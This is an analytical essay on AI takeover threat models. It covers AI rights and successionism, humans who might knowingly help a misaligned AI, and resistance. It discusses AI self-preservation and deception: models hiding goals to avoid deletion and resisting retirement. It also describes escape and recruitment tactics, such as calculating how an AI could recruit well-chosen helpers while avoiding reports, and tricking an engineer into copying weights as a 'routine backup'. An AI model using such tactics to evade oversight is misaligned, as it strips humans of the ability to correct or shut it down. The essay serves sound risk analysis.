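AI companies disagree about whether to take the possibility of AI suffering seriously. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, 2026). The ban took effect in November and covers only extreme cases, so users may still lose their tempers, write dark fiction or do research.

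Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he predicted that AIs would soon seem conscious and that many people would then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to avoid building AIs that seem conscious. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he has since called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

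Suleyman could be right about training even if he is wrong about consciousness. Tice and colleagues trained models on stories about good and bad AIs and found that such text can change how a model behaves. A model that learned to value its own survival might resist being switched off. But this is a prediction, and a company could teach a model both that its welfare matters and that it should accept being switched off.

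The argument is much weaker against a rule that bans users from being cruel to a model, because the rule gives the model no money, legal rights or access to anything. It might encourage people to think of AIs as conscious, and some of those people might then demand more for AIs. But a company that refused to discuss whether AIs are conscious could drive worried employees to act alone. Lemoine went public after his managers dismissed his concerns.

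### Would legal rights make conflict less likely?

Some people want to give AIs rights in order to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue that people and misaligned AIs could otherwise face a conflict they can avoid only by trusting each other. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace.

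Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and go to court. An AI could then sell people a new medicine and spend the money on its own goals. If trade raised each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 6, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still want to attack if it expected the other to, so the two sides would need some trust at the start. A promise alone not to switch AIs off would work less well, because people would gain nothing from keeping it and the AIs would have little reason to believe it.

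Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. An AI has a reason to hide its real goals if it expects people to delete it when they discover them, and less reason if it is allowed to pursue those goals legally. Barnett imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a person. If it could own property, it would do better to buy paperclips than to steal them and risk being switched off.

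One commenter replied that this is like giving burglars our money so that they won't break in. The commenter argued that wherever the law sets limits, some AIs will want something it forbids and will look for ways to get it secretly. Even an AI that owned property might profit from a pandemic, since it can't fall ill. Barnett answered that people also want different things and mostly live in peace, because their laws make cooperation worthwhile. The commenter thought human nature was a bigger reason, since most people badly want to fit in and an AI might not.

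Barnett's argument is most convincing for AIs that governments can still punish and that gain more from trade than they could take by force. Legal rights would give little protection against an AI that becomes much more powerful than its trading partners. They would also reduce a misaligned AI's need for human helpers. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit people to rent servers and acquire property for them, but an AI with legal rights could do both in its own name. Campaigning for AI rights may therefore make a takeover less or more likely, depending on which AIs get the rights and how capable they become.

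Smaller concessions carry less risk. The *Save GPT-4o* petition cites Anthropic's promise in late 2025 to preserve the weights of its models and interview them before retirement. A stored model can't act but still exists, so an engineer who fears that deletion is killing has less reason to smuggle it out. An AI that expects storage instead of deletion may also have less reason to resist retirement. Storage would not satisfy users who want to keep talking to the model, or an AI whose goals require it to keep running.

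## Who would side with a misaligned AI on purpose?

Some people might help an AI take power while knowing what it would do with that power. They differ from an engineer who copies a model to save it from deletion but may still want people to run the world. Some of these knowing helpers think AI should succeed humanity. Others expect the AI to reward them or defeat their enemies, and a very few want everybody dead. Revealing the AI's plan would not stop them, because they would already know it.

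### The case for succession

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as the children of human minds. He later argued that people should give the robots every advantage and retire when they themselves had nothing left to contribute. The comparison depends on the robots resembling people in some way, and Moravec expected them to learn human skills and, at first, to share human values.

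Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity. His argument has four steps: nobody governs the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

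The first and last steps are the most doubtful. Governments that agree on little else have banned some dangerous technologies, and the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it. Even if the argument works, it gives no reason to welcome the result. Sutton's reason comes from a view of cosmic history in which designed minds are the fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. He recommends embracing this "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk.

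He also grants that succession could go badly, and he wants any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". But according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI. These positions are hard to reconcile, because people must be able to refuse a change if it is voluntary.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that they would prefer it to humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025. When a former congressman said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro,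 2026) summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

Faggella's condition is that the successor must be worthy. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", which implies that some would not. A powerful AI with pointless goals would presumably not meet his condition.

Matthew Barnett, who wants to give AIs legal rights, argues that human control is the wrong test of a good future. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he questions whether preserving the human species should be the top priority in governing AI. He opposes violent disempowerment but distinguishes it from a peaceful kind in which people lose most of their influence but keep their rights and grow richer. Parents let their children gain power and pursue their own values, and Barnett sees no reason to refuse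 a sufficiently sophisticated AI the same freedom merely because it isn't biological.

Barnett also imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and rewrite its mind whenever it develops wishes of its own. Most people would be horrified, but he thinks many researchers propose something similar for AI.

Barnett's argument depends heavily on what AIs will want. Parents can safely give their children freedom partly because human children nearly always grow up to feel love, boredom and pain. He expects advanced AIs to have preferences at least as rich and varied as ours. Someone who expects them to care about only one dull thing could accept his principle and still regard their rule as a disaster. Barnett accepts that governments should extend freedoms to AIs cautiously and restrict those that behave dangerously.

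### From approval to help

A person can hold any of these views and still refuse to help an AI that lies to its developers and plans to seize power. Sutton wants the transition to be voluntary and Barnett wants it to be peaceful, but a seizure would be neither. Faggella would first have to find out whether the AI was worthy.

These conditions protect people only if supporters of succession apply them well. A developer who longs for a worthy successor may be too quick to believe he has found one, especially if the AI makes the case itself. He could also do harm without helping any particular AI. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Samuel's definition of successionists, which includes the belief that it is wrong even to align AIs with human values. An engineer who believed this might notice a model misbehaving and say nothing.

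Torres, a philosopher, complains that the word "successionism" hides a larger group who reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace our species. These people hope to become the posthumans themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. That plan requires an AI that does what they ask, so they have as much reason as anyone to oppose a misaligned one.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that utilitarianism, which it considers common at AI companies, could also justify replacing people. If only total wellbeing matters, and AIs could be happier than humans, a world full of AIs might be better. But a utilitarian would have to be confident that these AIs were conscious and happy. If that belief was wrong, the world would lose all its wellbeing for nothing, which is a very strong reason to wait.

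### How common are these views?

The American public strongly dislikes the idea of AI rule. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies might consider successes.

| Attitude | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
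| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Some of the people who didn't reject AI rule were probably unsure rather than in favour of it. On a question about a world without work, for example, 20% welcomed the idea and 15% didn't know. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes another poll, which found that about eight in ten American adults want AI kept under human control.

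Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about succession itself, and writers disagree about how common support for it is. Torres, in the Truthdig essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, calls the wish for AI to replace humanity fairly widespread in Silicon Valley and names Google co-founder Larry Page as a supporter. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks it is uncommon even in San Francisco, although she has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

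Public statements are also hard to interpret. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* considers the idea that humanity is a "bootloader", a small program whose only job is to start a bigger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took this as approval of human replacement. It could have been a gloomy joke, and even if he sincerely approved, we would not know what he would do if an AI asked him for help.

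A milder view, "handover", seems more popular. Its supporters want humanity to survive but would let a benevolent AI direct the future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote the essay he cites, so her estimate is probably an impression. The label is also contentious. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on a dispute about such ideas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

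People who support handover want to give power to an aligned AI, so they would help a misaligned one only by mistake. Some of them are more resigned to handover than keen on it. One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover wasn't his preference, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrives.

These attitudes could change as AI becomes more alarming. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the danger is painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This conjecture about why the idea might spread has no bearing on whether the idea is right.

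### What is an AI's promise worth?

A person might help an AI take power without approving of AI rule if he expects to benefit from it. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs recruit some of their human allies with "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs are in charge, and these allies know what they are helping the AIs do in return.

After a complete victory, an AI would have little need to keep such a promise. People keep their word partly because others will remember if they don't, but the AI would no longer need anyone's trust. Human revolutionaries have often turned on their allies for the same reason. The Tudeh, Iran's communist party, supported Ayatollah Khomeini after the 1979 revolution, and in 1983 his government banned the party and arrested its leaders.

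There are some reasons to expect better of an AI. An AI that controlled the world's economy could make a few thousand people very rich with a tiny share of its resources, so even a faint preference for honesty left over from its training might be enough to make it keep its promise. If several AIs had won together, they might also keep promises to seem reliable to one another. But an AI in this position has probably deceived its developers for months, which is evidence against its honesty. In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky himself expects that victorious AIs would by default run the world entirely according to their own goals, which might have nothing to do with human values.

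A careful ally would ask for the reward in advance or hold back something the AI still needed. Taking the reward in advance is ordinary payment, so the ally wouldn't have to rely on a promise. Holding something back is difficult for one person, because it would have to stay useful to an AI that kept growing more capable.

The promise might still be good enough for someone desperate. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 70 out of 100, a life with the AI's reward at 100, and death at 0. The AI needs her help to win, and she thinks there is a 20% chance it would keep its word and an 80% chance it would kill her. Helping has an expected value of 20 and refusing is worth 70, so she refuses. A political prisoner who rates his life at 5 would accept the same offer.

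Now suppose the woman believes the AI will win whatever she does and will kill everyone who didn't help. Refusing would no longer protect her life of 70, and a 20% chance of survival is better than none. If enough people reason this way, they could cause the victory they expect, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. A misaligned AI could therefore benefit more from people believing that succession is inevitable than from people believing that succession is good.

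In one online discussion, a participant imagined living under an alien species that oppressed him and was building AI. He said he would probably side with the AI systems, because there was a decent chance they would give him something in return. He expected no reward from the aliens, even if the ones he dealt with meant well, because he imagined them to be as bad as humanity at coordinating and keeping promises.

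Barnett replied that if people can rely on AIs to reward them, they shouldn't need a takeover to benefit. AIs could sell their work, earn money and gain influence lawfully, while humans retired in great wealth. This is a good challenge to anyone who trusts an AI's promises during a revolt but not in ordinary business.

However, a promise that is good enough for a prisoner may not be good enough for a whole society. The prisoner has almost nothing to lose, and his government might keep any wealth from peaceful trade, while most other people would be risking decent lives. Another participant objected that an AI seeking total power would at first look like one content with a modest share. It could keep its small promises while the law could still punish it, then break the large one.

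### Rulers who expect to stay in charge

A government is in a better position to bargain than a prisoner because it controls land, power stations and an army, and an AI that needs these has a practical reason to treat it well. In the scenario where Agent-4 writes to world leaders, more than a dozen governments accept its offer of weapons and technology. Such a bargain could hold for years and then fail once the AI had its own factories and no longer needed the government. A government losing a war might accept anyway, because its enemy would be the more immediate danger.

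Some rulers would not think they were siding with the AI, because they would expect it to serve them. In January 1933, Franz von Papen helped make Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany, confident that a mostly conservative cabinet could control him. Eighteen months later, Hitler's men murdered two of Papen's aides and put Papen under house arrest.

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He orders a private AI that never refuses requests to make the company's later models secretly loyal to him. A few submissive employees give him the access he lacks because he tells them he is investigating spies. The models then promote him in public. They also advise other ambitious people, but they help him and his allies more and quietly sabotage his rivals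 at important moments. He ends up making the real decisions for a figurehead president. Members of the team put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takeover happens first.

The story assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, but that nobody can confidently check what goals a system has. The project admits that these assumptions are in tension. If nobody can check, the chief executive's main evidence that the AI is loyal is what it tells him. An AI that was using him and would later turn on him would look basically the same from the outside.

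The AI Futures Project suggests that this risk might deter people from trying. It would deter cautious people, but they seldom attempt coups. A chief executive who expects a rival or a government to take his power next month may also prefer an ally he can't check to certain defeat. He would be complicit even if he was wrong about who was in charge, because he would know he was giving an AI power over people who had not agreed to it.

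### People who want everyone dead

A few people would help a dangerous AI because it was dangerous. The Truthdig essay separates those who want AI to replace humanity from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who want humans to disappear without a successor. Most of them are harmless. For example, a pessimist who thinks life contains too much suffering may only write books about it and choose not to have children.

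Torres has also written about "omnicidal" agents, people who would kill everyone if they could. The examples include Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school killers, who wrote in his journal about wanting to wipe out humanity. Harris had no way to do it, but an AI able to design weapons might give someone like him the means.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far greater means, including thousands of members, a great deal of money and trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. In March 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Even Aum was not strictly omnicidal, since Asahara taught that his followers would survive the apocalypse. The cult also relied on unwitting helpers, since most members knew nothing of the attack.

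In April 2023, an anonymous user gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT a list of goals that included destroying humanity. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to enlist another AI, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter, but it achieved nothing else. The user may have meant it as a joke or a warning, so the episode is poor evidence that they wanted anyone to die. It does suggest that when millions of people can use a tool, someone will give it the worst instruction they can think of. ChaosGPT was doing what its user asked, so it is a case of human misuse more than misalignment.

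There is no reliable count of omnicidal people, but they are clearly very rare. Those with Aum's money and skills are rarer still, and even Aum killed far fewer people than its leaders wanted.

They would also make awkward allies for most misaligned AIs. An AI that wants power needs working power stations and chip factories, at least until it can build its own, and an ally who wants to destroy everything might attack those first. A radical environmentalist would be unlikely to welcome an AI that planned to cover the countryside with data centres. Such an AI would probably have to lie to these people about its goals, and they would then count as deceived helpers.

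## Will some people always help, and would they be enough?

People who would knowingly side with a misaligned AI are rare, but there are eight billion people in the world. If only one in a million would do it, the AI would still have 8,000 potential helpers. It could also talk to millions of people at once, in any language, and lose little when most of them said no. If this is right, somebody will help with anything, so a takeover scenario doesn't have to include a reason why anybody helps.

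Writers tend to assume, more than argue, that some people will always help. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that AIs "could recruit human allies through many different methods", then turns to what the allies would do. The half-joking essay about willing traitors goes further. Its author expects an AI to pick out the few people who could help it most and befriend them before those people know how useful they are.

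The argument needs five things to be true. Willing people have to exist, and the AI has to find them. They need the right access or skills, and they have to do the job properly. If anyone the AI approaches reports it, the report has to come too late to stop the plan. Some of the best evidence comes from two governments that recruit strangers online on a huge scale. Iran looks for Israelis, and Russia looks for Ukrainians.

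### What mass recruiters find

Some people will knowingly help a hostile power, as Iran's recruitment of Israelis shows. The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment* reports that Israeli prosecutors had secured indictments in more than 60 cases by July 2026. The Washington Institute quotes a police superintendent saying that you could count the arrests of previous decades "on two hands". Israel Hayom's *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Iranian intelligence* (2025) reports that the overwhelming majority of recruits knew they were working with Iran, whose agents often introduced themselves as Iranian intelligence in their first message.

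Nearly all of these Israeli recruits earned a few hundred dollars at most, according to New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran*. One of the first, 72-year-old Moti Maman, told his interrogators that he didn't know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him a million dollars. "We are only human," he said, according to Crissy (2026) in *Iran’s Israeli spy network*.

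Still, 60 cases is very few in a country of about ten million people, even if the police have missed many more. In an earlier Iranian campaign, the "decisive majority" of Israelis approached refused to cooperate and broke off contact, according to *Iranian efforts to recruit extensive network of agents uncovered* (Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2019). Photographing a building for Iran is also a much smaller step than helping an AI take over the world, though an AI could hide that goal from the people it recruits.

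Finding the willing few is harder. The Jerusalem Post describes Iran's method as "fishing expeditions and luck". In May 2026, thousands of Israelis received texts offering money for intelligence work. Shalom Ben-Hanan, a former official of the Shin Bet, Israel's security service, thinks Iran might call it a success if one or two people in thousands agreed. Advertisers of dubious products get by with even lower response rates. In 2008, computer scientists tracked about 350 million spam emails for an online pharmacy and counted 28 attempted purchases.

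An AI should be able to do better, because it could hold a real conversation with each person, and many people already tell chatbots about their debts and grievances. But someone with a grievance wouldn't necessarily agree to help, so the AI would eventually have to ask people, and some of them would refuse.

Most of the people a mass campaign reaches have little to offer. About 22% of the Ukrainians whom Russia recruits for sabotage or terrorist attacks are minors, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's security service is teaching teenagers how to avoid recruitment*. A teenager can photograph a bridge but can't give anyone access to an AI company's servers. An adviser to the SBU, Ukraine's security service, says in LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026) that recruiters also look for old people and people with addictions.

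A few recruits do have access. The Israelis accused of spying for Iran include serving soldiers. In *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran*, Cohen and Ben Kimon (2026) describe a defendant whose contact asked him to recruit another soldier. This is worrying because an insider may already know which colleagues are unhappy or short of money.

Recruits are also unreliable. When the Washington Institute reviewed Iran's murder plots in Israel, none had succeeded, though the authorities had stopped several only at the last minute. Russia has done more damage. The Security Service of Ukraine counts over 300 acts of Russian sabotage and terrorism in 2026 in *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*, and says it and the police prevented 84 of them. A recruiter who doesn't care what happens to his helpers needs less from them. LB.ua reports that one Russian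 handler set off a bomb while two teenagers were carrying it, killing one and maiming the other.

Many people report these approaches. The SBU's chatbot for reporting them had received over 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and over 18,000 by February 2026. In the 18 months to April 2025, the authorities detained more than 600 people. These figures don't give a reporting rate, because they may cover different periods and nobody knows how many people just deleted the message. But a single report can prevent a crime and identify the handler, as one did in the Ternopil region, where a student reported an approach a few days after officers had given a talk at her school or college.

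Reports haven't stopped Iran or Russia from recruiting spies, because their recruiting is already well known and the police can't arrest an officer in Tehran. A misaligned AI running on its developer's computers would be much more vulnerable, because one credible report might get it switched off. It could pose as a human criminal or a foreign spy to mislead investigators, but then it would lose the people who would help it only because it was an AI.

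### The arithmetic of asking

Whether an AI could recruit helpers secretly depends heavily on how likely people are to report it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI approaches 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 2% chance of reporting it. It can expect about ten helpers and twenty reports. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about two in a billion.

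Now suppose the AI approaches only ten people but chooses them well, so that each has a 50% chance of agreeing and the same 2% chance of reporting it. It can expect five helpers, and there is about an 82% chance that nobody reports it.

| People approached | Chance each agrees | Chance each reports | Expected helpers | Chance of no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 10 | Two in a billion |
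| 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 20 | Two in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.02% | 10 | 82% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 5 | 82% |

Doubling the number of willing people in the crowd gives the AI twice as many helpers but doesn't reduce its risk of being reported. The large campaign would be as safe for the AI as the small one only if at most one person in 5,000 would report it.

An AI that needed only one helper could ask people one at a time and stop at the first yes. In the crowd of 1,000, each person is twice as likely to report the AI as to agree, so it would have only about a one in three chance of getting a yes before somebody reported it. With the well-chosen people, its chance would be 96%. The number of willing people therefore matters much less than how likely the people the AI asks are to agree rather than report it.

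The 50% figure is the most doubtful, since it assumes that the AI can predict very well who will agree. Spy agencies traditionally tried to improve their odds by vetting people at length. Israel Hayom's *This is how Iran recruited dozens of Israeli spies* (2025) reports that Iran has given this up and sends mass messages instead. A human recruiter has to choose between vetting people and contacting many of them because he can get to know only a few at a time, but a popular chatbot could get to know millions of people over a year and then ask ten of them.

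The calculation also treats each person's decision as independent and final. But a public warning can make everyone more likely to report, and someone who agrees to help may later go to the police.

### How long can helpers keep a secret?

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that famous conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the Moon landings, would need too many people to stay silent. If each of N people has a chance p of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate of exposure, r, so the chance that the secret comes out within t years is 1 − e^(−rt).

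He estimated p from three American scandals. The first was PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, for which he assumed 30,000 people and six years of secrecy. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials left black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people, 25 years). The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests (500 people, six years). His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure, but only 125 could keep it for a century.

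These figures are very shaky. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, found a calculus error that affects groups whose size changes. Grimes published a correction that left his main results unchanged. The data are a bigger problem because, as Robbins points out, Grimes counted the NSA's entire workforce, including janitors, as party to PRISM. If only 300 people knew, each was a hundred times more likely to leak, and the five-year limit falls from 2,500 people to about 25.

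Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could study only conspiracies that came out, so people may be better at keeping secrets than his examples suggest. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's argument that the three scandals were exposed by people who worked for the same institutions and found out, not by the conspirators. If that is typical, an AI's helper inside a company has to hide what he is doing from everyone he works with, and counting only the people in on the secret misses much of the risk of exposure.

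The model is least useful for small groups. At the lowest rate, ten conspirators would have about a one in 24,000 chance of exposure in a year, which is hard to believe when Israel keeps catching cells of about that size. Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders such as the police, and none of his examples was a small plot. The formula also gives odd results for huge groups. Its yearly rate can't rise above one, so a secret that everyone on Earth knew would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

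Robbins nevertheless accepts that a large group is very unlikely to keep a secret. That counts against scenarios in which thousands of people knowingly help an AI for years without anyone finding out. It counts much less against scenarios in which the AI does the planning itself and hires people who don't know what their work is for, since they have no secret to leak. Hagen adds that a conspiracy only has to stay secret until it succeeds. That might take an AI a week.

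### What if nobody acts on the report?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a single report ruins the plan, but people often ignore warnings. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed flaws in the FBI's forensic tests, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. Hagen describes a similar failure at Tuskegee, where Peter Buxtun went to the press because his managers hadn't taken his worries seriously. The police might also ignore a receptionist who told them that a computer had offered her money to unplug a camera.

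Suppose the authorities act on only one report in ten. The AI that approaches 1,000 people then has about a 14% chance of avoiding being caught, up from two in a billion, so it would still probably be caught. The AI that approaches ten people has a 98% chance of avoiding it, up from 82%.

In practice, the authorities consider reports together, so twenty people who describe the same strange offer in the same week are much more convincing than one. But an organisation with a reason to ignore the first warning may ignore all of them, as the FBI did with Whitehurst's letters. An AI company that badly wants to keep its best model running could have such a reason.

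### What if one person is enough?

A single well-placed traitor can do enormous harm. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and the Soviets executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, on and off, for more than twenty years. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI employee, told a superior that he suspected Hanssen, but the FBI did not act on it.

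Both men volunteered, so nobody had to approach a colleague who might have stayed loyal and reported it. Volunteers could solve the same problem for an AI. People do come forward to work for AI when the work seems harmless, as they did on RentAHuman. A volunteer for something worse would first have to know that the AI wanted help. He might tell a chatbot in private that he thinks it should be free, though its developer may be able to read that conversation too.

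But if the AI needs one particular kind of person, it has far fewer than eight billion people to draw on. Suppose only twenty employees could copy a model out of a company, and each has a 1% chance of being willing. The chance that at least one is willing is about 18%, and if the job takes two, the chance that enough are willing is about 2%. With 200 such employees, the chance that at least one is willing would be 87%. These numbers are invented too, but real insiders who spy are also rare. About four million Americans have security clearances, and prosecutors charge only a handful of people with spying in most years, although that count leaves out everyone who hasn't been caught.

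It is therefore safe to assume that an AI will find someone to collect a parcel, and probably someone to commit a crime. But a scenario in which one of twenty particular engineers is a traitor needs a reason for it, such as a workplace full of people who think AI should succeed humanity. Alternatively, the AI could trick one of the engineers into thinking the copy was a routine backup, and then it wouldn't need a willing helper.

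## Would people organise to resist?

Even an AI with many human helpers can take power only if everyone else fails to stop it. Organised resistance is coordinated human action to stop, shut down or defeat AI systems that are taking power. At the start of most scenarios, people own the servers, run the power stations and command the armies. A writer whose scenario ends with the AI winning has to explain why people make so little use of these advantages.

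| Reason resistance is weak | Example | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Bostrom's AI acts openly only once it is sure to win | The AI can finish before anyone cuts the power, and its preparations stay hidden |
| No awareness | Sable conceals its abilities from Galvanic | The AI fools its developer, outside investigators and other AIs, and no helper talks |
| Disagreement | The committee in *AI 2027* votes 6–4 | The evidence stays inconclusive until it is too late, and a false alarm would be expensive |
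| Dependence | People need the companies in Critch's Production Web to survive | Shutting the systems down would do more immediate harm than leaving them on, and nobody has kept a substitute |
| Defeat | Christiano's cautious states fall behind | The AI and its supporters are stronger than the people who do act |

Some of these explanations are hard to combine. People usually take years to become dependent on a system, which gives somebody time to notice what it is doing. Each additional helper who might talk makes secrecy less likely. Disagreement requires the least of the AI, which could survive despite being slow, fairly weak and widely suspected if its opponents couldn't agree on what to do.

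Awareness is also a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* ranks warning signs by level. At level 2, incidents in real use are isolated; at level 3, they form a consistent pattern across different uses; and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The incidents of summer 2026 seem to fit level 3 at least. At least some people would therefore probably know that AI systems can misbehave, but they might not realise that a particular system was seeking power.

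### Would it look like a conflict with an AI?

One online essay argues that people would never see themselves as fighting an AI, because they would experience the conflict as ordinary disputes with one another. Suppose a misaligned AI manages freight for a shipping company and wants control of a port. The company bids for the port and promises faster unloading and lower prices. The mayor wants the investment, but the dockworkers' union objects, and an economist accuses the union of protecting its own jobs. A security researcher warns that the AI is accumulating power, but she has no proof and sounds a little alarmist. People reading about these events in the local newspaper would think the dispute was about the port.

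The essay's first reason is that real threats are ambiguous and people fear looking foolish. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is seizing power, and shutting it down would cost the country £50 billion. Avoiding a 10% chance of losing everything is worth far more than that. But if she shuts it down, voters will see the bill and not the disaster she may have prevented. If she waits, she will probably turn out to have been right. Waiting may therefore be better for her career even when a shutdown is better for the country.

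The second reason is that humanity has no way of making decisions as a group. An AI could be useful to one political party, industry or country, which would then have a reason to defend it. It could also respond to lawsuits with better lawyers and to protests with better publicity. On this view, people lose long before any fighting, when the AI's attempts to gain influence begin to succeed slightly more often than people's attempts to reduce that influence.

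A good objection to the essay is that people don't always underreact. Within a few weeks in early 2020, governments told about half of humanity to stay at home, at enormous cost. Americans are already suspicious of AI, and a few frightening incidents could turn that suspicion into severe restrictions. But the pandemic also supports the essay, since many governments acted late and even masks became a partisan issue.

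An AI that has to keep looking helpful is also constrained. It has to do useful work, obey most instructions and avoid anything that would settle the argument about it, and investigators get another chance to find proof each year. Critics of the essay asked why a powerful AI would accept these constraints when a sudden attack would be quicker. The slow approach makes most sense for an AI that isn't yet confident of winning a fight, and such an AI is also easier to stop.

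Finally, people would probably have AI systems of their own. Unless those systems shared the rogue system's hidden goals, they could search for evidence and match its lawyers.

A series of Twitter polls in 2023 were meant to find out which step of an AI takeover people doubt. In the scenario, the AI was loose on the internet, smarter and much faster than people, able to copy itself, and determined to kill everyone. But it couldn't improve its own intelligence or invent fundamentally new technology, so it had to make money, hire people, prevent rival AIs from appearing, gather power and take control.

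Respondents mostly accepted that the AI could earn money and hire people. They were most doubtful that it could stop rivals. For this step, 48.6% said it would probably fail and 43.7% said it would probably work. Asked about the plan as a whole, 34.1% thought the AI would win and 49.1% didn't, while the rest only wanted to see the results. Excluding that last group, about 41% thought the AI would win.

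Multiplying the answers for the separate steps would give the AI much worse odds than that. The pollster concluded that largely the same people, about 30% of respondents, were rejecting one late step after another. They seem to have doubted the whole idea of such an AI more than any particular part of the plan. He was highly confident that people wouldn't shut the AI down, because many would profit from it and the rest would have no central machine to switch off. His followers are an unusual group, and their answers are evidence of what people find plausible rather than of what would happen.

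### Rule by consent

In the mid-sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why millions of people obey one tyrant. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands. His subjects provide all the others, including the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. La Boétie argued that they don't have to fight the tyrant, because he will fall if they stop serving him.

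The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers need people to accept their authority, work for them, lend them skills, supply them with goods and punish the disobedient, and that people can refuse to do any of these things. In 1942, for example, Vidkun Quisling's pro-German government in Norway ordered teachers to join a fascist union. Most refused. The police arrested about a thousand of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but the others held out, and Quisling dropped the plan because he could hardly run the schools without them.

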